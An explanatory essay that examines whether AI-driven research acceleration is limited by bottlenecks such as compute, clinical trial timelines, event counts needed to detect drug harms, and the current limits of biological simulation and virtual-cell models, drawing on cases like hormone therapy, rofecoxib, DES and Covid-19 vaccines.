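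Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI developers responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing can easily replace thinking, and vice versa, companies should have bought much more computing power per researcher. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering different years for each company. Their estimate of this elasticity was 2.58, well above 1.

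Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that a company learns little from small experiments and needs tests close to the size of its largest models. These models have grown so much that the cost of each such test has risen faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. When the researchers counted these large tests instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

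The two estimates use data from the same companies but give opposite answers, and there are good reasons to distrust both. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

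The answer may also differ between parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes and uses the sum of their computing power. If AI keeps making one process more efficient but can't improve the other, total efficiency eventually stops rising. AI might do very well at making models cheaper to run, which is easy to test, and less well at finding new architectures, which takes large experiments.

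If chips are the bottleneck, the rest of the economy would get only moderately better models in the first two years. The other bottlenecks would matter less because there would be less AI capability for them to limit.

### Can intelligence remove the bottleneck?

The argument so far assumes that the slowest step stays in place, and optimists dispute this. People redesign processes when one step holds up the rest, they argue, and AI could do the same much faster. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation in which automated engineers end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks" to automating everything.

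Amdahl's formula supports this argument. In the ten-year project with six fixed years, unlimited intelligence made the project 1.67 times as fast. If a redesign cuts the six years to three, the limit doubles to 3.3. A company with very capable AI would gain little by speeding up the fast steps further, so it would use the AI on the slow one. It might replace a physical test with a calculation, run two steps at once, or find a product that doesn't need the step.

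High returns would also draw investment to the scarce input. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, once AI work had grown tenfold, the other input received 91 percent of all income. Jones notes that weak links earn high returns because they are the source of scarcity. Doubling the scarce input in that example would raise output from 1.8 to 3.3 times its starting level, while infinite AI with no increase in the scarce input would raise it only to 2 times. If the scarce input is labour, robots may eventually supply it. Inventions can also raise the elasticity itself, as prefabricated walls did for builders who lacked bricklayers.

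Anthropic similarly suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may be a skill that organisations improve over time, and perhaps their most important one. It responded to the shortage of code reviewers by using an automated one. The company tested this tool on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

This is a good result, but the test measures only what AI adds to human review, because people had already missed those bugs. To learn whether it could do without human reviewers, Anthropic would also have to count the bugs that people catch and Claude misses. Some steps are slow because they are checks, and a company that removes one may be accepting more mistakes.

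Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a careful version of the optimistic case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists five things other than intelligence that limit progress:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have ideas that no existing accelerator can test
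- complexity, since even a very powerful AI could not predict a chaotic system far ahead
- constraints from people, including laws, habits and the need for consent
- the laws of physics, such as the speed of light

Amodei expects several of these limits to loosen with time. AI could design in vitro experiments that replace slower animal experiments, build instruments to collect missing data, and help improve the clinical trial system. He does not expect AI to get around the laws of physics. He estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

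Amodei's estimate implies a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, a single process can speed up tenfold only if the part that nobody can shorten is at most 10 percent of its original length. In a ten-year project with six fixed years, that part is 60 percent. The estimate therefore requires either that AI redesigns most of the slow steps or that biology advances mainly through many discoveries made in parallel. The second is quite plausible, because researchers working on one disease don't usually have to wait for those working on another. But Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

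His estimate is also more about science than about the economy. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* observes that three of the five benefits in the essay come from research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Epoch finds no clear argument in the essay that using AI across the economy would bring high growth. A laboratory could become ten times as productive without changing how a steelworks runs.

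The case for rapid change is strongest for work that is slow because skilled people are scarce. If reviewing code, planning experiments or drafting contracts holds up a process, and AI can do the work well enough, a company can run as many copies as its computing budget allows. Such bottlenecks could disappear within months of AI becoming able to improve itself without human help, at least where no one requires a person to approve the work.

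Chips, electricity and laboratory space are harder to increase. Anthropic accepts that chip production and the expansion of power grids could limit AI progress itself. Money can relieve these shortages, but not immediately. Cunningham and colleagues note that one AI company with growing revenue can buy more chips without raising their price much. If every company tries to do the same, the price rises until someone builds more factories. AI might design a better factory very quickly, but people would still have to build it.

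Neither intelligence nor money can shorten the wait when people need to observe what happens over a set period. A company that wants to know what a drug does after twenty years of use has to wait twenty years, even if it recruits ten times as many patients, unless it can measure something earlier that predicts the result.

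## Why long-term drug effects take decades to learn

Before the decades of observation can begin, someone has to design the drug, get permission to test it and find people willing to take it. Better AI could shorten some of these steps a lot and others hardly at all.

### Where the time goes

AI helps most directly with designing drugs. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites averages of 4.5 years to discover a drug and one more year to test it before any human takes it. These averages predate modern AI. An AI that could reliably propose good molecules might cut the 4.5 years drastically, though chemists would still have to make the molecules and test them on cells.

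Next, a company in the United States has to file an application, called an IND, before it tests a new drug in people. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), puts the average time between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its application at 380 days. The application takes effect after 30 days, and ethics review and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months. If these steps follow one another, more than two years can pass before the first patient takes the drug, which is too long to count as "quickly".

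Biology causes little of this delay. In Australia, trials can begin within 70 days of the final protocol, the plan for running the trial. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) notes that some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first trial needs, and estimates that trimming applications could save 6 to 12 months. AI could draft the applications and contracts in hours, but hospital lawyers and ethics committees would still have to approve them. The United States could also match much of Australia's speed without AI.

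Drug development also pauses between trials, and these gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). HealthDay's *FDA Moves to Real-Time Clinical Trial Patient Monitoring, Faster Drug Review* (2026) reports that the FDA has tested a system that shows its scientists results as they arrive, and that the agency hopes to eliminate the gaps.

Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). AI can search medical records for patients who qualify for a trial, but it can't increase their number. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs for the same disease, their trials would compete for the same patients and recruitment might slow.

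The trials take longest. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 2.3 years for phase I, which mainly tests safety, for 2011 to 2020. It gives 3.6 years for phase II, which tests for signs that the drug works, and 3.3 years for phase III, which tests it in larger groups. Regulators then take 1.3 years, bringing the total to 10.5 years. If recruitment takes 16 months of phase III, about two years remain for treatment, observation and analysis.

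Other measures give somewhat shorter times. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time from IND to approval was 7.0 years for drugs in programmes meant to speed up development and 8.3 years for the rest. The FDA's own review accounts for little of that time, since its target is ten months, or six for priority drugs.

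AI has not made the process faster so far. An executive at the trial-services company IQVIA reports in Applied Clinical Trials that the whole clinical programme took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, and blames slow decisions and handovers between trials, which AI might well improve. Roland (2026), also at IQVIA, describes one encouraging result in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. At small drug companies, 75 percent of programmes that used AI succeeded in phase I, a substantial advantage over similar programmes without it. Phase II success rates were about the same, and too few drugs had reached phase III to compare. The sample is small, but if the advantage lasts, companies will waste less time on drugs that fail, though the drugs that succeed will still take as long as before.

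Finally, a drug's effects take time to appear. This latency can be minutes for an allergic reaction and decades for a cancer. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that even an excellent drug has to go into human bodies, which need time to develop side effects. AI could help doctors notice an effect sooner once it appears, but it can't shorten the latency.

### Counting events

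It can take years to prove that a drug is harmful, even when the harm starts on the first day. Suppose a drug raises the rate of heart attacks by 25 percent. Researchers give half the participants the drug and the other half a placebo, then count heart attacks in each group. Chance alone will make the two counts differ, so the researchers need enough heart attacks to tell the drug's effect from luck.

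The precision depends on the number of events rather than directly on the number of people. If d events occur in total, split roughly evenly, the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' rates has a standard error of about 2/√d. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, which means that the observed effect has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want 80 percent power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect four times out of five. That adds another 0.84 standard errors, so the true effect has to equal 2.80 of them:

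ln 1.25 = 2.80 × 2/√d

d = 4 × 2.80² / (ln 1.25)² ≈ 630

If 0.3 percent of participants have a heart attack each year, observing 630 heart attacks takes 630/0.003 = 210,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year. A trial with 10,000 participants would need 21 years, while one with 210,000 would need only one. Large harms are much easier to detect. If a drug doubles the rate, the same formula requires only about 65 heart attacks.

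More participants don't help with latency, however. Let L be the number of years before the harm begins and N the number of participants. Ignoring recruitment, deaths and dropouts, the time T needed to detect the 25 percent rise is roughly

T = L + 630 / (0.003 × N)

| Participants | Years needed if the harm begins at once | Years needed if it begins after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21 | 36 |
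| 50,000 | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| 210,000 | 1 | 16 |
| 2,100,000 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

This resembles Amdahl's law. With unlimited participants, the second term would fall to zero, but the 15 years would remain. Even if everyone on Earth took the drug tomorrow, nobody would see the harm in the first year.

It matters why a harm takes decades to come to light. The delay may come from biology, from too few events, or from nobody looking. The reasons were quite different in three well-known cases.

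### Hormones after menopause

Doctors began giving women hormones in the 1940s to delay health problems of ageing, and by the 1990s these were the most commonly prescribed medications, according to *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* reports that millions of American women took them partly on the assumption that they would prevent heart disease. Decades of observational studies had compared women who took hormones with women who didn't, but such comparisons can mislead because women who choose a treatment may be healthier to begin with.

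The Women's Health Initiative tested the assumption in a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, described in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002). Each woman took either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators planned to run the trial for 8.5 years but stopped it in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* lists more coronary heart disease, strokes and blood clots among women on the hormones, but no effect on overall deaths. The added risk to any one woman was small.

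Breast cancer results from a hormone therapy trial show why the number of events matters. *Effects of menopausal hormone therapy* gives a rate 26 percent higher in the hormone group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from no increase to 59 percent. The width of that interval implies about 290 breast cancers, or roughly 0.3 percent of the women each year. With 290 events, a trial has only about an even chance of detecting a 25 percent rise, and the result was borderline. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that with longer follow-up the estimate barely changed, to 28 percent, but the interval narrowed to between 11 and 48 percent. That implies about 740 cancers, more than the 630 in the example, and leaves much less doubt that the rate was higher in the hormone group.

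Most of the delay came from the fifty or so years in which doctors prescribed hormones before anyone ran a randomised trial on this scale. After that, researchers had to wait for enough cases to occur. Observing 630 breast cancers in one year would have taken about 210,000 women. The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative reports that the whole initiative, including its other trials and an observational study, took from 1993 to 1998 to enrol 161,809. Biology may have contributed too. The extra breast cancers at first occurred mainly in women who had taken hormones before the trial, which suggests that long exposure mattered.

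More than two decades after the trial stopped, researchers still disagree about what its results mean for younger women, since most participants started hormones long after menopause. In February 2026 the FDA (2026) approved new labels for six hormone products, without the prominent warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. It cited randomised studies in which women who started within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and deaths. Some of the researchers behind the original warning dispute FDA officials' broader health claims for hormones.

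### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach. A trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious gut damage but unexpectedly came with more heart attacks. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that the heart attack rate was five times as high as with naproxen. But nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the researchers could suggest that naproxen had protected the heart, not that rofecoxib had harmed it.

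That was in 2000. Other researchers raised concerns in 2001, and a 2002 analysis using unpublished data held by the FDA found a statistically significant rise in serious cardiovascular events, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Merck kept selling the drug until 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe made the naproxen explanation untenable. Merck had designed the trial to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. *Effects of aspirin and non-aspirin nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that the trial lasted three years and had nearly 1,300 people in each group, with 46 events involving blood clots in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. The total of 72 is just above the 65 that the formula requires to detect a doubling of risk.

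Biology can explain little of this delay, because the heart attacks were already visible in VIGOR. The main problems were too few events in a placebo-controlled trial and too little urgency about the events people had already seen. British health records also contained too few events at first. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* uses them to estimate an increase in risk of 48 percent in the drug's second year on the market and 46 percent in its third, but only the third-year estimate rests on enough events to rule out chance.

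A capable AI would probably have helped. It could have pressed for a placebo trial in 2000 or, with the institutions' permission, combined the data they held separately. Several of the years between VIGOR and the withdrawal look avoidable.

### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is closer to what Anthropic seems to have in mind. From 1938 to 1971, American doctors prescribed this synthetic oestrogen to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* estimates that two to four million pregnant women took it or similar drugs. In the 1960s, doctors noticed a cluster of women aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that was very unusual at their age. Their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. About one in 750 exposed daughters developed the cancer.

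A study of these cases established the link in 1971, 33 years after doctors started prescribing the drug. Roughly the first half of that delay was biological, because the oldest daughters did not reach 15 until the mid-1950s. No trial of any size could have found the cancers in 1940. The rest of the delay came about because the disease was rare and nobody was following the children. Even a study that followed 1,000 exposed daughters for decades would have found only one or two cases on average, though that might have been enough to raise suspicion because the cancer was so unusual.

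Other effects took even longer to detect. A comparison of 3,650 DES daughters with 1,202 unexposed women found no increase in cancer overall, but the women were only 38 on average, and the median age at breast cancer diagnosis is about 67. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* reports that later studies did find an association with breast cancer. In 2022, half a century after American doctors stopped prescribing DES in pregnancy, White, Weir and colleagues were still using cancer registries to measure how the daughters' risk changed as they aged (*Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*).

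An AI in 1938 could not have observed these cancers early. It might have predicted them from the chemistry of oestrogens, or at least advised someone to keep track of the children. But regulators may not accept a prediction as a substitute for an observation.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines compressed

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how much drug development can speed up when enough people want it to. Medicines for infectious diseases that European regulators approved over a ten-year period had a median clinical development time of 7.3 years, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*. The vaccines from Janssen and from Pfizer and BioNTech took eight months. That is about eleven times as fast as the median, slightly more than the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects for biology as a whole.

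Most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, with governments bearing much of the financial risk. Regulators started reading data while the trials were still running. Recruitment was fast because many thousands of people wanted to take part. The design work drew on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and vaccine technology.

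The companies could not speed up the body's immune response, and participants in the Pfizer trial still waited three weeks between doses. Before authorising a vaccine for emergency use, the FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Covid-19 was spreading so fast that cases accumulated within months. Pfizer's main analysis, in a trial of about 43,000 people, was based on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Researchers need fewer than 630 events to detect an effect that large.

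A trial of a dementia drug would have none of these advantages. The disease progresses slowly, the drug's effect may be modest, and ten times the money would not make patients decline faster.

After the rollout, doctors found rare cases of heart inflammation following the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, mostly in young men, and a rare clotting disorder following the Janssen vaccine. If a harm strikes one recipient in 50,000, a trial that vaccinates about 20,000 people will probably include no cases. These harms appeared soon after vaccination but were too rare for the trials to detect, and mass use revealed them within months. Researchers also had to wait to learn how quickly protection faded. No one has yet observed the effects after twenty years, although vaccine side effects usually appear within weeks.

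### Approval comes long before long-term knowledge

Billions of people took these vaccines without twenty years of data, which is ordinary in medicine. Regulators approve a drug when its known benefits appear to outweigh its known and likely risks, even if no one has yet taken it for as long as future patients might.

The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell drugs for serious conditions based on early signs of benefit. From 2009 to 2018, the main trials behind these approvals had a median length of 10 months and a median of 164 patients, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. By a common rule of thumb, if none of n patients suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 164 patients that is 1.8 percent, so a trial could miss a side effect that kills one patient in 55, though someone dying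 of cancer might reasonably accept that risk.

Regulators then learn more while patients take the drug. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 new cancer drugs with accelerated approval later received a new warning or some other safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. For new drugs in general, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a 20 percent chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* looked at drugs that regulators or companies withdrew because of harm. For those launched after 1960, it found a median of 10 years from launch to first withdrawal. The first report of harm came after a median of only 4 years, which suggests that much of the delay was institutional and that better analysis could reduce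 it.

Anthropic's example is therefore true but proves less than it seems to, because medicine can change a great deal before anyone knows a drug's long-term effects. Hormones had become the most commonly prescribed drugs by the 1990s, but the Women's Health Initiative didn't report its results until 2002. If AI designed a good treatment for pancreatic cancer, patients would want it at once, and few would ask about its effects decades later.

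It is less clear whether such a drug could arrive within two years. An Australian-style start of 70 days, a 10-month trial and a 6-month review add up to about 18 months. That leaves six months to design the drug, make it and run the earlier safety tests. This is very tight, but perhaps possible for very ill patients whose tumours shrink quickly or not at all. Wong and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval currently spend a median of 4.9 years in clinical development before the FDA review begins. New uses for drugs already on the market could spread faster, since doctors can prescribe them without a new approval.

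If AI multiplied the number of new drugs, more people would be taking drugs with unknown long-term effects, and a harm like that of DES could affect many of them before anyone noticed. One such disaster might also lead regulators to demand longer trials for all other new drugs.

The wait does delay medical change when the benefit takes decades to appear. If healthy 40-year-olds take a pill to prevent dementia at 75, no trial can quickly show that it works, and without that evidence regulators have little reason to accept even modest risks. To approve the pill within a few years, they would have to rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement, such as a protein level in the blood, that stands in for dementia.

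## Whether simulation can replace the waiting

A surrogate endpoint would shorten the wait for a dementia pill. An accurate enough simulation of the body might remove the wait, because a computer could simulate thirty-five years of a patient's life in an afternoon. This is the most direct objection to Anthropic's drug example. If it succeeds, more intelligence can make it possible to learn a drug's effects over decades of use without waiting decades.

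### The case for computing decades in hours

Law & Liberty's op-ed *The Coming Acceleration* (2025) makes the boldest version of the claim, arguing that recursive AI could run millions of virtual experiments in parallel and settle in days questions that once took decades. In its more modest example, an AI proposes an antibiotic, tests it on millions of simulated biological systems and gives the best candidate to a human researcher, who still has to put it through clinical trials. Antibiotics also work within days, so there is little waiting for simulation to replace.

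Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, has a more developed plan. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he has dreamed for over twenty years of simulating a cell well enough to run experiments on it, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of single proteins, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of biological molecules interact. The next steps might be to simulate a chain of such interactions, then a yeast cell, and eventually a whole organism. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis believes that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient". But he would still use the laboratory to check results, and discovery is only the first part of developing a drug.

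Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to disputing the company's drug example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June 2026, he writes that many slow and expensive clinical steps "may soon be done via AI simulation or analysis". He lists toxicity prediction, dose selection, simulated control groups and new surrogate endpoints, which he considers particularly important for ageing and brain diseases. None of these simulates twenty years of drug use, so his view is compatible with Favaro and Clark's. Other commentators have tended to repeat Favaro and Clark's sentence, as Ojha does in *The Capitalist's Conscience*.

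A stronger argument for simulation is that a drug's late effects build up from what it does to cells every day, which researchers could measure from the start. They also need to predict only the average effect on many patients, which is easier than predicting one person's future. AlphaFold shows that a model can sometimes predict a result without simulating every physical step. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, yet AlphaFold finds a plausible shape within seconds because it has learned common patterns in how proteins fold.

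An AI could also choose drugs whose effects are easy to predict. It might prefer a molecule that acts on one well-understood protein and leaves the body within hours, much as engineers prefer a steel whose behaviour they know. A good designer would simplify the prediction problem in this way before trying to solve it, though people who argue about simulation tend to treat the drug as given.

### What a simulator needs

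A simulator needs rules for how the body changes, values for the quantities in those rules, and the patient's condition at the start. Its makers also need past outcomes to check it against. Pharmacologists have all of these when they predict how much of a drug will be in the blood tomorrow. They know roughly how fast the liver and kidneys remove the drug, they can measure those rates in each patient, and a blood test soon shows whether they were right.

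Simulating a body atom by atom would avoid the need for biological rules, but it would be far too slow. An adult body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and standard molecular simulations advance in steps of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Simulating twenty years would take 3 × 10²³ steps, or about 2 × 10⁵¹ atom updates. A computer doing a billion billion updates per second would take several million billion times the age of the universe.

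Any practical simulator therefore has to simplify, perhaps by representing an organ with a few dozen quantities. Its makers have to choose which processes to leave out, and a process too slow to matter in a two-year trial may determine the outcome in year twenty.

Suppose a drug has caused no symptoms in a two-year trial. In one model of the body, the drug is harmless. In another, it kills 3 percent of some type of cell each year, and patients feel nothing until only 55 percent of those cells are left. Both models fit the trial result, because in the second, 94 percent of the cells remain after two years. But in the second model, patients fall ill around year twenty, when about 54 percent remain (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Parkinson's disease develops somewhat like this, since people lose a large share of their dopamine-producing cells before they notice a tremor.

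Thinking harder about the trial's data can't show which model is right, because both fit it equally well. A brilliant scientist might find one more plausible on chemical grounds, but that judgment would rest on data about other drugs. She could also notice that the models disagree about how many of the cells are left, which is measurable today. If a scan or biopsy at year two could distinguish 94 percent from 100, nobody would have to wait until year twenty to learn that the drug does damage.

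Predicting when patients will fall ill takes more precision, because a difference of two percentage points in the early measurement shifts the onset of illness by a decade. If the drug kills 2 percent of the cells each year instead of 3, 96 percent remain after two years instead of 94, and patients fall ill around year thirty instead of year twenty.

Much better scientists would help most by finding ways to answer a question about year twenty with a measurement in year two. That works only if someone has thought of how the harm could arise and can measure the right cells. The news site Transformer makes the fullest case against simulation. It points out that researchers can't watch the cells in a biopsy change, because measuring a cell's contents kills it. It also argues that AI can't simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded inside a living body. That may be too strong,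 since a good theory can predict things no one has seen, but biologists have few theories that good for whole organs.

Hassabis has three tests for whether today's AI can solve a problem. The problem must involve a huge number of possible combinations, there must be enough data or a simulator that can generate more, and the AI needs a clear goal. Protein folding passed all three, with data from about 150,000 structures that structural biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years. Predicting a drug's effects after twenty years fails the second test, because the FDA has approved only about 2,000 distinct drugs, and for most of them nobody has systematically followed patients for decades.

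Asimov Press notes that companies train most of their drug-development AI on data from animals and from cells in dishes, which represent human biology imperfectly. It suggests running more small, early trials in people to learn how drugs work. AI could make good use of the results, but only after someone has run the trials.

### Weapons, aircraft, weather and plastic

Simulation has replaced a lot of testing in other fields. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then it has relied on supercomputers, inspections of ageing warheads and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Weapons scientists know the physics, can check their programs against more than a thousand earlier American tests, and mostly simulate designs that those tests covered.

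Even so, they wanted new data on how plutonium ages. They mixed in a more radioactive form of the metal, which made radiation damage build up about sixteen times as fast, so four years in the laboratory represented about sixty in a warhead. This worked because the same process, radioactive decay, caused the damage, only at a higher rate.

Aircraft designers also know the relevant laws, although they have to approximate turbulence. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. The company still flew the 787 for twenty months before regulators certified it. Boeing had estimated that the plane's lithium-ion batteries, a new component, would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two of them did so when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Decades of data about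 wings did not help Boeing predict how these batteries would fail.

Weather forecasters know the equations and can check their predictions every day, yet their forecasts of day-to-day weather are of little use beyond about two weeks, because small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about twenty days, because an error grows a thousandfold in ten doublings.

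A drug trial is more like climate than weather because it concerns averages. That makes it easier to simulate, but even averages can be hard to predict. In 1979 experts estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. The UN's climate panel gave the same likely range in 2013, although computers had become more than a million times faster. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, largely by combining several kinds of observation. Climate scientists had models that fitted the past about equally well but predicted different amounts of future warming, and they couldn't choose between them with computing power alone.

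Heating plastics and packaging is a simpler way for manufacturers to predict how they will age. If the chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C, a rise from 25°C to 65°C makes them 2⁴ = 16 times as fast, so ten years of ageing take about 7.5 months. This assumes that heat only speeds up the process that would have made the material fail anyway. If the plastic softens at 60°C, a test at 65°C doesn't measure how it would age at 25°C.

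Patients can't be heated to 65°C, so toxicologists use the nearest equivalent, giving animals very high doses. But a high dose can overwhelm the liver and cause harm that a normal dose never would.

| What people want to predict | Are the laws known? | Past outcomes for checking | Real tests that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an old warhead works | Yes | More than 1,000 explosions | Materials, parts and small experiments |
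| How an aircraft flies | Yes, with approximations | Decades of flights | Wind tunnels and test flights |
| Next week's weather | Yes | New ones every day | Daily comparison with the actual weather |
| How a plastic ages | Only for familiar reactions | Samples kept at room temperature | Slow tests alongside the fast ones |
| A drug's effects after 20 years | Mostly not, above the level of molecules | Perhaps 2,000 drugs, few of them followed closely | Trials and monitoring of patients |

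If AI found reliable laws for how organs age, drug safety testing would rely more on simulation, as aircraft design does, though aircraft designers still test the finished product.

### How well models predict a single cell

Virtual-cell models give a rough idea of how far biological simulation has come. In a typical test, researchers turn one or two genes up or down in a cell, and the model has to predict how the activity of thousands of other genes will change. This is far easier than predicting dementia, because the test involves only one type of cell and the result is known within days.

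*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven models on such tasks. One task used data from a line of leukaemia cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models could learn from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other half. The main baseline simply added the change caused by gene A to the change caused by gene B to predict the effect of raising both.

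Every model did substantially worse than adding up the two genes' separate effects. About 4 percent of the responses in the data were surprises, where two genes together did something their separate effects didn't suggest. No model found these more reliably than a rule that predicts no change. When the models predicted the effects of single genes they had not seen altered, they couldn't consistently beat a simple average of earlier experiments.

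A simple linear model trained on gene-altering experiments in another type of cell did best. Training on millions of undisturbed cells, as the large models do, added little. This suggests that the field needs further experiments more than it needs cleverer models, though Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

Other tests support this, at least in part. *Systema*, a 2025 benchmark, used ten datasets and found that simple averages performed about as well as established models. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prediction models with three simple baselines and found no consistent advantage for the complex ones on broad trends. It also tested all nine on cancer cells that differed more from the training cells. The correlation between predicted and real responses fell by only 3 percent, but there was a 21 percent drop in the overlap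 between the fifty genes each model predicted would change most and the fifty that actually did. A model can therefore score well overall and still miss the genes that matter for a side effect.

For unfamiliar drugs, two models correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall about 81 percent of the time, but their predicted responses were less than 30 percent of the real size. A simple additive model predicted the size most accurately but got the direction right only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Both errors are serious for long-term safety. If a simulator underestimates a small daily effect by two-thirds, its estimate of the total effect over twenty years will be badly wrong.

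Some researchers think such tests are unfair. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the poor results largely to the scoring methods. This may be right, because Mao and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changes with the score. But Alwani and Wang report in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* that predictions from these models make it harder to work out which genes control which. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute as unsettled.

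The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly competition to measure progress on virtual cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results in 2025. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports significant improvements, for example in identifying which genes respond, but the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task, in which models must predict how six cell lines respond to being disturbed without having been trained on examples of those responses. The competition provides no new training data. If the winners do well, that will be good evidence that virtual cells can make accurate predictions about unfamiliar cells.

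The models of 2026 are a poor guide to what a self-improving AI could do. AlphaFold also arrived after decades of disappointing attempts. But simulation still has very far to go, as some people building virtual cells acknowledge. Eric Xing, whose company GenBio AI plans to release a virtual cell soon, calls the project "a simulator of biology". Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) reports that the aim is to weed out weak drug ideas early, not to replace trials, and that researchers are not close to building a virtual human.

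Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that AI will speed up biology only once experiments become easier and faster. AI could help make them so by designing better instruments and running laboratory robots. Virtual cells could improve quickly after full recursive self-improvement because a laboratory can run a million cell experiments in parallel, but running studies in parallel doesn't shorten the time needed to observe twenty years of ageing in people.

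### What regulators accept

Regulators already accept simulated evidence for some questions. In 2008 the FDA agreed that a simulator of type 1 diabetes could replace animal tests of the software that controls insulin pumps. For ibrutinib, a blood cancer drug, it accepted simulations in place of some trials of how other medicines change the drug's level in the blood. In both cases the result can be measured in patients within hours or days, so the modelers could check many predictions against real data.

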